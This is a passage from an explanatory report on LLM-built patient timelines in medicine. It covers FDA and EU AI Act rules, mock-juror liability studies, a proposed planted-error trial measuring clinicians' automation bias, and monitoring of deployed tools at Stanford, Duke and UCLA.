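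In any of the four versions, a function that detects an urgent condition such as sepsis or a stroke and raises an alarm is a device, even if it uses only ordinary data from the record. A vendor should expect to need FDA authorisation for such an alarm. The alarm doesn't necessarily make the rest of the product a device, because the FDA has a separate policy for products that combine regulated and unregulated functions. Recommendations shown to patients instead of professionals also fall outside the exemption.

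### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes. The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Such software still fails Criterion 3, but the FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements (a policy lawyers call enforcement discretion) if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

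The FDA's examples show how far this goes:

- Software may estimate a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours, the FDA will regulate it.
- Software may name a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", provided that a clinician reviews and finalises it.
- Software may assign a patient with chronic low back pain to one care pathway, such as conservative treatment or referral to a spine surgeon.

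The back pain example is uncomfortably close to the invented patient. If the pain has lasted since January, such a tool might well recommend conservative treatment, which usually includes exercises and would be right for most people with back pain. But neither pathway in the example leads to a scan of the pancreas, and the FDA wouldn't have reviewed the tool before the doctor used it.

"Suspected pancreatic cancer" probably wouldn't qualify as a single diagnosis for this patient, because diabetes and a change of diet are a reasonable alternative explanation. The National Law Review points out that the guidance doesn't explain how the FDA will judge whether an option is the only appropriate one. The criterion is also circular, because someone has to rule out the other options before the software can show just one, and doing so is a large part of making a diagnosis.

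Buyers should not confuse enforcement discretion with approval. The software is still legally a device, the guidance isn't binding, and the FDA could change its policy without a new law. A vendor's claim that a product "doesn't need FDA clearance" is not evidence that the product is accurate.

Covington also notes that the FDA places more emphasis on usability. The agency wants software to show the details most relevant to the decision first and avoid overloading the user, with further detail available as needed. A timeline with an overview and source links fits that approach, but a developer could also use it to justify leaving out a routine weight measurement.

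### Automation bias and urgent decisions

Law firms have described the FDA's treatment of automation bias in nearly opposite ways. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that the agency removed a discussion of automation bias and time-critical decisions, which lets software do more without counting as a device. AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* reports that the FDA highlights automation bias and still regulates software for time-critical decisions.

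The guidance largely supports AGG. As JD Supra says, the FDA removed its discussion of automation bias and urgent decisions from Criterion 3, but it now covers both under Criterion 4. The agency says automation bias can cause errors of both commission and omission, and that it increases when a user has to act urgently, because there isn't enough time to consider other information.

The drafting probably caused some of the confusion. The National Law Review reported that the 6 January version still mentioned time-critical decisions at least once in connection with Criterion 3. The FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January with a "minor correction" that deleted a reference to such decisions. Several examples in the guidance still cite Criteria 3 and 4 together.

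For urgent software, the move makes little practical difference because a tool has to meet all four criteria. The FDA says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't meet Criterion 4, and the new leniency towards single recommendations applies only to software that does. The level of automation is less decisive because the FDA considers it but sets no threshold. The FDA also doesn't require developers to measure how often clinicians follow wrong output, and says only that some developers may need to run usability tests.

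### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act names automation bias in the law itself, in Article 14. Whether that article covers a timeline depends mainly on medical device law:

1. **Is the tool a medical device?** This depends on its intended purpose, as the manufacturer describes it. Software that only stores records or does a simple search generally isn't a device. Software that analyses a patient's record to support a diagnosis generally is. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11*, an explainer of the EU's guidance on software, advises developers to write down the intended purpose before they make design decisions.
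2. **Does it need an outside assessment?** Under Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher. Devices in these classes need an assessment by an independent organisation called a notified body.
3. **Is it high-risk?** An AI system that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk under the AI Act if the device needs an outside assessment. Article 14 then applies.

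A list of notes in date order would probably stop at step 1. A timeline whose vendor promises to help doctors find missed diagnoses could go through all three steps, even if it never names a disease.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, in its current wording, requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to enable the people overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output, particularly when the system supplies "information or recommendations" for human decisions. This duty therefore covers a high-risk timeline even if it makes no recommendations.

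Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act's provision on automation bias is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt that it will do enough. The provider has to make it possible for users to be aware of the bias, but over-reliance happens in the hospital, where the way work is organised can contribute to it. The hospital's duty is to assign oversight to people with the right skills. Enforcement is also difficult, because proving that a clinician relied too much on a system may require knowing the right decision. Regulators often won't know it, unlike researchers who plant the errors themselves.

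Wrong advice still misled physicians who had AI training in Qazi and colleagues' first trial, which is another reason for doubt. A provider might satisfy Article 14 with just a paragraph in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards companies use to show compliance should refer to current research on automation bias.

### The date of 2 August 2028

The original AI Act would have applied these duties to AI in regulated products from August 2027. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July, delayed them until 2 August 2028. The new date is in the amended Article 113, as published in the Official Journal.

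If a vendor lawfully puts a timeline tool on the EU market before that date, the high-risk duties apply only once the vendor significantly changes the tool's design. Replacing the LLM might count as such a change, but the amendments don't settle that. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, which may matter to publicly run hospitals.

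The Commission proposed moving medical devices to a list of products exempt from most of the AI Act's requirements, but Gleiss Lutz reports that the Council and Parliament rejected the idea in May 2026. The final text moves only machinery to that list. The Commission must still specify, by 2 August 2027, where device law already gives equal protection, so that some of the AI Act's duties can be limited. Article 14 is among the articles it may limit. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) adds that a separate revision of device law could make that law the main framework for medical AI.

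Providers of even a plain timeline tool, and the hospitals that use it, must already take measures to support AI literacy among their staff. The 2026 amendments make clear that they don't have to guarantee any particular level of literacy.

### What mock jurors thought

Device rules apply mainly to the company. If a patient is harmed, a court may have to decide whether the clinician was negligent, and some experimental evidence exists on how jurors would judge that question.

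Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment published in Nature Health on 10 March 2026. The 282 participants read about a patient who had a CT scan to check for bleeding in the brain. An AI system correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleed. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, adds that the patient then received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can make bleeding worse. The patient suffered irreversible brain damage and sued.

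Half the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. The others read that the radiologist had looked once before the flag and again after it.

| When the radiologist read the scan | Jurors who found a failure in the duty of care |
|---|---|
| Once, after the AI flag | 74.7% (106 of 142) |
| Before the AI flag and again after it | 52.9% (74 of 140) |

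The difference is about 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The radiologist made the same mistake with the same result in both versions, but jurors found against the radiologist less often when there had been an independent reading first. Even then, slightly more than half did.

The experiment can't separate the effect of reading the scan twice from the effect of reading it before using the AI. A third group, in which the radiologist read the scan twice after the AI flagged it, would have separated the two. The participants also judged a short written case without hearing from lawyers or expert witnesses or discussing it with other jurors.

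AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that in an earlier experiment by the same team, with the same brain bleed, 56.3% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved. That is close to the 52.9% for the double reading, so giving an opinion first may remove most of the extra blame for contradicting a correct AI. But the comparison is rough because the two figures come from separate groups of participants.

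Michael Bernstein, who led the research, told AJMC (2026) that each practice has to weigh the extra time it takes to read every scan twice against the lower legal risk. His colleague Grayson Baird, quoted by Penn State, worries that radiologists have a strong incentive not to disagree with AI, since a wrong disagreement "will be used against you". Patients then undergo follow-up tests they may not need. Liability can therefore encourage the over-reliance that clinicians are meant to watch for under the AI Act.

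### Blame for errors the clinician couldn't see

The radiologist in the jurors' case had the scan and the AI's flag, but a doctor using a timeline may not have the relevant fact or any sign that it is missing.

Suppose the timeline omits the June weight, the doctor continues with diabetes tablets and back exercises, and another hospital finds a pancreatic tumour in November. The doctor could truthfully say that the screen showed no weight loss. The patient's lawyer could answer, also truthfully, that the nurse's note was in the record all along and that the vendor had warned users to check the record.

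The US exemption makes this problem worse. A timeline that qualifies as decision support avoids FDA review partly because the doctor can check the basis for its output. That reasoning holds for the entries on the screen, if the doctor has time to check them, but not for a missing entry, which the doctor could find only by searching the record the timeline was supposed to save them from reading. The doctor may then be blamed for an error the vendor was in a better position to prevent.

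The earlier juror experiment suggests that an AI's failure doesn't excuse the clinician much. When the AI and the radiologist both missed the bleed, 50% of participants sided with the patient, not significantly fewer than the 56.3% without AI. The proportion fell to about a third when participants also learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Jurors might be more lenient towards a doctor whose timeline omitted a note, since the radiologist could have seen the bleed on the scan, but the experiments didn't test this.

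A hospital can reduce the unfairness by auditing how often its timelines omit relevant events and keeping a copy of what each doctor saw. Both could help or hurt a doctor in court. A lawyer could argue that a doctor who had seen the audit figure should have opened the record, and usage logs might show that the doctor opened no source links. The hospital should decide in advance which checks it expects and allow time for them. A policy requiring doctors to verify everything would mostly protect the hospital, because nobody could follow it in a short appointment.

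A buyer can also ask for a contract that makes the vendor responsible when the timeline omits an event recorded in the documents the software received. Vendors will probably resist, and the buyer may learn from their answer how far they trust their own figures.

### Where a timeline still has a legal advantage

In the US, a timeline still has a clear regulatory advantage over an urgent alarm. Its advantage over a non-urgent risk score or single diagnosis shrank in January 2026, because vendors can now offer some of these without FDA review. It never had much advantage over a ranked list. A vendor who chose a timeline mainly to avoid regulation now has less reason to offer only a timeline, even though the evidence on automation bias hasn't changed.

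In the EU, a patient timeline loses most of its regulatory advantage over a tool that names diseases once the vendor promotes the timeline as a help with diagnosis. Both would then probably need an outside assessment, though the tool that names diseases might fall into a higher risk class if its mistakes could cause serious harm.

If a case goes to court, a doctor who used a timeline can't be accused of contradicting an AI diagnosis, because the timeline didn't give one. But missing a 7 kg weight loss is much harder to excuse when it was on a one-page timeline than when it was among several thousand items in the record.

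US and EU rules would probably treat the tool proposed for the invented patient's practice differently. The tool warns the doctor if the plan leaves the weight loss uninvestigated. In the US, the warning could probably stay outside the device rules because it isn't urgent and shows the patient's weights and the guideline behind it. In the EU, it would probably make the tool a medical device and, from August 2028, a high-risk AI system. In both places, recording the plan before seeing the warning would give the doctor something like the radiologist's first reading. But if the doctor then dismissed a correct warning, the record would show the disagreement, and some doctors may order a scan just to avoid that.

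## Testing the tool with clinicians, before and during use

US device rules don't require developers to measure how often clinicians follow wrong output, and no published trial appears to have compared a timeline with a diagnosis on the same patients. A hospital or vendor that wants to know whether its timeline limits automation bias will therefore have to run its own study. Once the tool is in use, the hospital also needs a way to notice if the timelines get worse or clinicians check them less carefully.

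### Three versions of the same cases

The study would randomly assign clinicians to three groups. Clinicians in every group could open the full record, so they would all have a chance to find the truth.

| Arm | What clinicians see | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Record alone | The record as the hospital stores it | None |
| Timeline | The record and a timeline | Missing entry, wrong date, doubtful diagnosis shown as certain |
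| Timeline plus diagnosis | The record, the same timeline and an AI diagnosis | The same three, and a wrong diagnosis |

For the invented patient, the planted errors might look like this:

| Planted error | On the screen | In the record |
|---|---|---|
| Missing entry | No weight after January | 75 kg on 8 June |
| Wrong date | Weight loss begins in April, after the diet advice | Weight loss "from February" |
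| Doubtful diagnosis shown as certain | "Mechanical back pain" | "Likely mechanical back pain" |
| Wrong diagnosis | "Type 2 diabetes; weight loss due to diet" | Weight loss that began before the diet |

Each clinician reads the cases of 12 different patients. Six cases have a faulty timeline, two for each of the first three errors. Two more have a correct timeline but a wrong diagnosis, which only the third arm sees. The last four have no planted errors in any arm.

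For the six faulty timelines, clinicians in the third arm also see the diagnosis that the faulty history suggests, since a model working from that history would probably make the same mistake. The main comparison is whether clinicians catch fewer of the six faults when they see a diagnosis that fits the faulty timeline. A model that reads the whole record might get the diagnosis right even if the timeline is missing an entry, and the mismatch could alert the doctor. A larger trial could include such cases.

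The cases should come from real patients whose final diagnosis is known, with identifying details changed. Some patients should have had nothing serious. Otherwise, a doctor who orders a scan for everyone would get a perfect score. Clinicians should also be able to request a simple test, such as a new weight measurement, and receive the result.

Half of the timelines are faulty, a far higher share than in a working clinic, so participants may become suspicious after the first few. Starting with two clean cases would help, as Dratsch and colleagues did with ten correct suggestions. The researchers should tell participants beforehand that the tool can make mistakes, without saying where, and explain the planted errors afterwards. Participants also need a time limit close to that of a real appointment, because with unlimited time the group working from the record alone could find everything.

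### What to count

The trial needs five outcomes, which the researchers should register before the first clinician takes part.

**Diagnostic accuracy** needs separate figures for correct and faulty output, for the reasons given in the section on measurement. The average across all 12 cases can point to the wrong winner. Suppose the results are:

| Arm | Accuracy with correct output | Accuracy with faulty output |
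|---|---|---|
| Timeline | 80% | 65% |
| Timeline plus diagnosis | 88% | 50% |

If half of the outputs are faulty, the timeline wins by 72.5% to 69%. If 10% are faulty, the diagnosis wins by 84.2% to 78.5%. The two arms are equal when a share q of outputs is faulty, such that:

80 − 15q = 88 − 38q

This gives q = 8/23, or about 35%. When q is lower, these hypothetical clinicians do better with the diagnosis, even though it makes them more vulnerable to errors. The calculation assumes that both tools are faulty equally often, which the hospital would have to check.

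**Errors caught** is the main outcome for automation bias. A clinician counts as catching an error if they state the correct fact or say that the entry is wrong. A correct plan isn't enough, because a doctor who weighs every patient might order the right scan without noticing that the June weight was missing. That doctor should get credit for accuracy but not for catching the error.

Evaluators should measure **time** with the software's logs rather than clinicians' impressions. In the Stanford summary pilot, physicians' sense of reduced effort was greater than the time they actually saved, according to *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (Stanford, 2026).

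**Sources opened** should include whether the clinician opened the passage that exposes the error. Together with the written answer, this can roughly separate the three ways of going wrong that Manzey and colleagues describe. A clinician who never opened the nurse's note skipped the check. One who opened it but didn't mention the weight probably looked at the note without taking the weight in. One who mentioned the weight but kept the AI's diagnosis saw the contradiction and trusted the AI over the note.

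**Confidence** is the clinician's own estimate, from 0 to 100%, that the diagnosis is right. If clinicians average 80% confidence on both clean and faulty cases, but are right in 80% of the clean cases and only 50% of the faulty ones, the tool's errors are making them less accurate without lowering their confidence. This is more dangerous than a drop in accuracy that clinicians notice, because a doctor who has doubts may order another test.

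### How many clinicians the trial needs

Suppose the researchers expect clinicians to catch 50% of the faults when they also see a diagnosis and 70% when they see only the timeline. The usual formula for comparing two percentages gives the number of readings each arm needs, where a reading is one clinician working through one faulty case:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

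The 1.96 limits the chance of announcing a difference when there is none to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The part in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance, and the bottom line is the square of the difference. With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.7:

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.21) / 0.04 = 90.2

Rounded up, that is 91 readings per arm, but only if every reading comes from a different clinician. Here each clinician reads six faulty cases, and some clinicians check everything while others check nothing. Six readings from one person therefore tell us less than one reading from each of six people. If readings by the same clinician correlate at 0.2, the required number grows by:

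1 + (6 − 1) × 0.2 = 2

Each arm then needs 182 readings. At six readings per clinician, that takes 31 clinicians (182 / 6 = 30.3, rounded up), so three arms need 93. The DigiTeam trial also randomised 93 physicians.

Giving each clinician more cases only slightly reduces the number of clinicians needed. Doubling the faulty cases to 12 each doubles the reading, but the multiplier rises to 3.2, so each arm still needs 25 clinicians, six fewer.

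The sample size depends most on the expected difference between the arms. In the study by Biro and colleagues, doctors corrected only about a third of the faulty drafts, so the assumed catch rates of 50% and 70% may both be too high. Rates of 30% and 50% would require the same number of readings, because the difference and the chance variation are the same. But if the timeline raised the share of errors caught from 50% to only 60%, each arm would need 129 clinicians.

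The trial could also easily miss a difference on any one kind of error. If 31 clinicians per arm each read two cases with a missing entry, the 62 readings per arm give only about a 56% chance of detecting the same 20-point difference. A hospital that cares most about missing entries should use more of those cases and fewer with wrong dates. Comparing accuracy across all three arms would take about 40 clinicians per arm to detect a difference of the same size, after adjusting for the three comparisons.

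A crossover design, in which each clinician uses both versions, could need only about 25 clinicians instead of the 62 in the two timeline arms. Fewer are needed because comparing clinicians with themselves removes the differences between careful and careless ones. Gao, Balu and colleagues (2026), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, used this design to test Scout, a record-search tool at Duke Health in North Carolina. They found no sign that its effect depended on whether clinicians used it in the first or second half of the trial, but they planted no errors. A clinician who discovers a missing weight in the first half will probably check more carefully in the second, so separate arms are safer for measuring over-reliance.

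Another of their methods is worth copying. Gao and colleagues chose their sample size by simulation:

1. They assumed values for the effect of the tool, the differences between participants and the remaining random variation.
2. They had a computer generate 5,000 imaginary trials from those values.
3. They analysed each one as they planned to analyse the real trial, and counted how often the effect was statistically significant.
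4. They repeated this with larger and smaller variation.

A simulation can also account for differences in case difficulty, which the formula above ignores. If all 93 clinicians read the same 12 cases, the result may depend on those 12 patients. It would be better to prepare about 40 cases and give each clinician a different selection.

### ChatEHR at Stanford

Studies of tools in live use are much larger than most laboratory experiments, but researchers use them to answer different questions. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, which Stanford built to let LLMs read a patient's record. Clinicians can type questions in a chat window inside the record. ChatEHR also runs seven "automations", which are fixed tasks such as screening patients for transfer to another site.

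Stanford opened the chat window to about 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians in September 2025, after a pilot with 150 users. Users first had to watch a training video that stressed verifying the answers. By the time of the report, 1,075 people had completed the training and together held more than 23,000 sessions in about three months. Around 100 people used the chat window on a given day. Summaries were the most common request, at about 30%.

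To track errors, the team used an AI judge, meaning a second LLM that checks the first one's work:

1. A program cuts the summary and the patient's record into short overlapping pieces.
2. For each piece of the summary, it finds up to 200 pieces of the record with the most similar meaning.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro decides whether those pieces support every fact in the summary.
4. If not, it classes the unsupported fact as a hallucination, which has no basis in the record, or an inaccuracy, which contradicts it.

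In 719 summaries from routine use, the judge found an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary. Half had no more than one of these errors. When people reviewed errors from the pilot, the most common problems included wrong numbers, statements attributed to the wrong person, and events in the wrong order. Ordering errors are a concern for timelines because their purpose is to show events in the correct order.

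This method can't find missing entries because it starts from the facts in the summary. ChatEHR users also choose which documents and dates the model reads, and only a third of sessions included every available type of data. A summary could leave out the invented patient's June weight because of the user's selection, and the judge would not detect the omission.

Shah and colleagues warn that users may check less as they get used to AI-written text. They recommend logging how often users open source documents, but don't report any such figures. At the time, ChatEHR didn't link each fact to its place in the record, though the team planned to add these links. Shah and colleagues also didn't measure the time saved by the chat window. Their estimate of $2.2 million a year in savings assumes that each question saves ten minutes of searching.

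### The Scout trial at Duke

Scout is closer to a patient timeline because it attaches a citation to every claim. Clicking a citation opens an "evidence card" with the original passage.

In the trial, 20 clinicians and other staff from seven specialties each completed ten cases, five with Scout and five with the record alone. The tasks included preparing a patient's case for a tumor board. Senior physicians graded the finished work without knowing whether Scout had been used.

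| Measure | Record alone | Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 9.67 minutes | 6.03 minutes |
| Perceived workload (0 to 100) | 32.8 | 24.1 |

Participants were 37.6% faster with Scout, and their workload scores fell by 8.7 points. On a ten-point scale, completeness rose by 0.84 points (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.24). Accuracy was about the same, at 0.20 points higher with Scout (−0.20 to 0.61). Yet participants felt they had performed slightly worse with Scout. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel less sure of work they checked than of work they put together themselves. That doubt may be useful if it makes users check Scout's output.

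The trial shows that a tool with citations can save time without lowering the quality of the finished work. But the graders saw only the finished work, so the trial doesn't show how many of Scout's mistakes the participants caught. With little extra effort, researchers could count how many of the mistakes in Scout's original output remained in the participants' answers. This would measure over-reliance directly, though with so few participants and an unknown number of mistakes, the count might be too small to prove much.

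The researchers also had an AI judge, GPT-4.1, review 70 Scout outputs, and it flagged 51 errors. They then checked all 187 claims in the outputs for five patients by hand:

| Judge's verdict | Claims | What people found |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the record | 170 | All 170 supported |
| Not supported | 17 | 11 supported, 6 not |

Most of the 17 flagged claims were thus false alarms. Sometimes the judge had missed evidence that Scout had cited correctly, and sometimes it had flagged an accurate paraphrase. Of the six remaining claims, two were true but lacked a proper citation, and four were wrong.

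A hospital that accepted such a judge's count without checking it would overstate its error rate about threefold. If ChatEHR's judge had the same share of false alarms, ChatEHR's error count would fall from 2.33 per summary to about 0.8, though that judge used a different model and may be more accurate. The first judge is still useful for screening, since it missed no errors in the 170 claims it passed. Its true miss rate could still be nearly 2%, or higher if mistakes cluster in particular patients.

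### What clinicians ask for

*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) followed Scout from September 2025 to August 2026, when 2,635 users gave it 80,465 tasks. An LLM sorted the requests by the form of answer users wanted and, separately, by the work involved.

The most common request was for a "narrative summary or timeline", at 40.5%. Requests for direct answers to questions, such as whether a patient was on immunotherapy, made up 21.8%. Timelines weren't counted separately from summaries, so at most 40.5% of requests were mainly for a timeline.

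Recommendations are just as hard to isolate. The category "evaluate or derive" accounts for 14.7% of tasks, but it combines recommendations and risk assessments with calculations and checks of whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. The earlier pilot gives a slightly better idea. Of its 6,641 requests, Gao and colleagues classed 1,375 (21%) as concerning patterns over time and 567 (9%) as clinical reasoning or decision support, with some requests in both groups. Clinicians seem to ask for the patient's history much more often than for a judgement, perhaps partly because they know that Scout isn't meant to give judgements.

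Yeh and colleagues write that Scout doesn't diagnose or recommend treatment. But one user asked it to determine how urgent an emergency patient was, and another asked for an intensive care "assessment and plan". The study doesn't report how Scout answered. A buyer who wants a tool that doesn't make clinical judgments should send it requests like these and read the replies.

The study also shows how a decision about cost can leave entries out of a timeline. A search of a patient's full history cost a median of $1.51, compared with $0.13 for the last 30 days. Duke removed the "all history" shortcut, which users had chosen for 31.7% of tasks in May 2026, and offered a two-year window instead. Users can still enter earlier dates by hand, but a busy doctor may not, and the timeline would then omit a heart attack in 1998 unless a recent note mentions it.

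Duke also found two defects while expanding access. In one, the model misread descriptions of medicine doses and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the mistake. Duke found the defect before any affected text entered a patient's chart, and instructed the model to copy the wording instead of calculating doses. In the other, Scout could write an answer without any evidence when a search failed, so the team moved the evidence check to just before the final answer.

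Duke lets users save and share requests, with stricter tests as more people use them. A small group can try a shared request if it succeeds more than 85% of the time for accuracy, completeness and relevance in at least five cases. The next stage requires at least 30 evaluated runs. The first test is weak because a request tested on five cases passes if it succeeds in all five, and one that works only 55% of the time would do that about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). That test may be acceptable for five colleagues who check every answer, but passing it is little evidence of how the request will perform across a hospital. Even 30 runs without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

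### UCLA's trial of Epic's summaries

Clinicians may also ignore a tool. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool to Reduce Ambulatory Provider Cognitive Task Load* describes a 90-day trial in which UCLA randomly gave half of 284 outpatient clinicians access to summaries written by a tool inside Epic's record system, while the rest worked as usual. The tool could read at most 30 notes or 24,000 characters, according to Syfrah's copy of the trial's registry entry (2026). That limit is roughly 1% of the longest record in the section on building timelines.

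Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) summarises the results, which the researchers posted in August. The system produced 74,474 summaries, and clinicians interacted with 14.2% of them. The share fell from 21.5% in the first month to 10.5% in the third. Task load for preparing for visits fell by 27.4 points on a 400-point scale, but the tool saved only 1.2 seconds of charting time per visit. Of the users, 57.1% raised concerns about inaccurate information or the tool's limitations.

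Clinicians may have used the summaries so little because they found mistakes and learned to distrust them, which would be appropriate if the mistakes were common. Or the summaries may have told them little they didn't already know, since many outpatient clinicians see the same patients repeatedly. The figures don't show whether clinicians checked the 14.2% they did use, so low use doesn't rule out automation bias.

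The outcomes UCLA lists cover workload, time, burnout, usability, satisfaction and patients' experience, but not whether clinicians catch errors or follow wrong output. The ChatEHR report measures use and unsupported claims, the Scout trial measures speed, workload and quality, and the later Scout study measures requests and adoption. All four leave open whether clinicians rely too much on the tools, despite involving thousands of clinicians between them. A hospital can't find out by collecting more of the same data, because logs of real patients don't show which entries were wrong.

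### Monitoring and when to pause the tool

Voluntary reports are a poor basis for monitoring. Scout's pilot users rated only 4.2% of its answers. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) reports that feedback on a record assistant fell once a European hospital moved from a pilot to routine use by 1,028 people. Users also can't report a missing entry unless they find it some other way.

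Stanford monitors whether the system runs properly, whether its output is accurate, and whether it has the intended effect. It keeps sets of test records with answers that clinicians have agreed on, and reruns the tests when a model changes. A hospital using a timeline should also track whether entries are missing and whether doctors check the timeline. The thresholds below are suggestions for a mid-sized hospital, which should set its own before launch.

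| Check | How often | Threshold and response |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | Every report | Pause after one confirmed case of another patient's data on a timeline, or of a fault that contributed to serious harm |
| Documents received from each clinic | Daily | If a clinic's notes stop arriving, show a warning on every affected timeline |
| Missing entries, in 50 randomly chosen records | Monthly | Pause if 50 or more of about 500 relevant events are missing |
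| Wrong entries, five in each of 200 timelines | Monthly | Pause if 60 or more of 1,000 are wrong |
| Test records with known events | Before any change of model or instructions | Keep the old version if the new one misses more events |
| Source links opened | Monthly | If the rate falls to half its first-month level, bring the next planted-error test forward |
| Planted-error test, 20 doctors with three invented records each | Every six months | Pause if they catch 21 or fewer of the 60 errors |

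To audit for missing entries, a staff member reads the record and lists the events that meet the inclusion criteria before looking at the timeline. At half an hour per record, this takes 25 hours a month, making it the most time-consuming part of the plan. An AI judge can help find wrong entries if people confirm its flags, but it can't replace this audit.

The threshold of 50 allows for chance. If the tool normally misses 6% of relevant events, the audit should find about 30 missing. Missing entries cluster in certain patients, and the estimates below assume that this doubles the variance. A tool that hasn't changed would then reach 50 in about one month in 200. If the share missing doubled to 12%, the audit would trigger a pause in the first month more than four times out of five. A rise from 6% to 8% would trigger a pause in only about one month in eight, so to catch a slow decline the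 hospital should also plot the monthly figures and investigate a steady rise.

The planted-error test repeats the trial on a small scale, using invented records so that no patient is at risk. If doctors normally catch half of the errors, they would catch 21 or fewer by chance in about one test in 40. If they catch fewer errors than usual, the hospital can no longer count on them to correct the tool, even if the timelines are as accurate as before. The hospital should find out why before switching the tool back on. The doctors may need practice, or a new layout may have hidden the source links.

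Pausing the whole tool would send doctors back to searching records with thousands of items. With a two-layer tool like VISTA Architect, the hospital could instead switch off only the events that the LLM extracted and keep the date-ordered list of notes, results and prescriptions, which an ordinary program builds. One named person should have the authority to do this without waiting for the vendor or a committee.

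The daily count of documents could help the invented patient soonest. If the blood pressure clinic's notes stopped arriving in May, a monthly audit of 50 records might not include any of that clinic's patients. The daily count would show the gap within days, and the family doctor opening the timeline in June would see a warning that the clinic's recent notes were missing.
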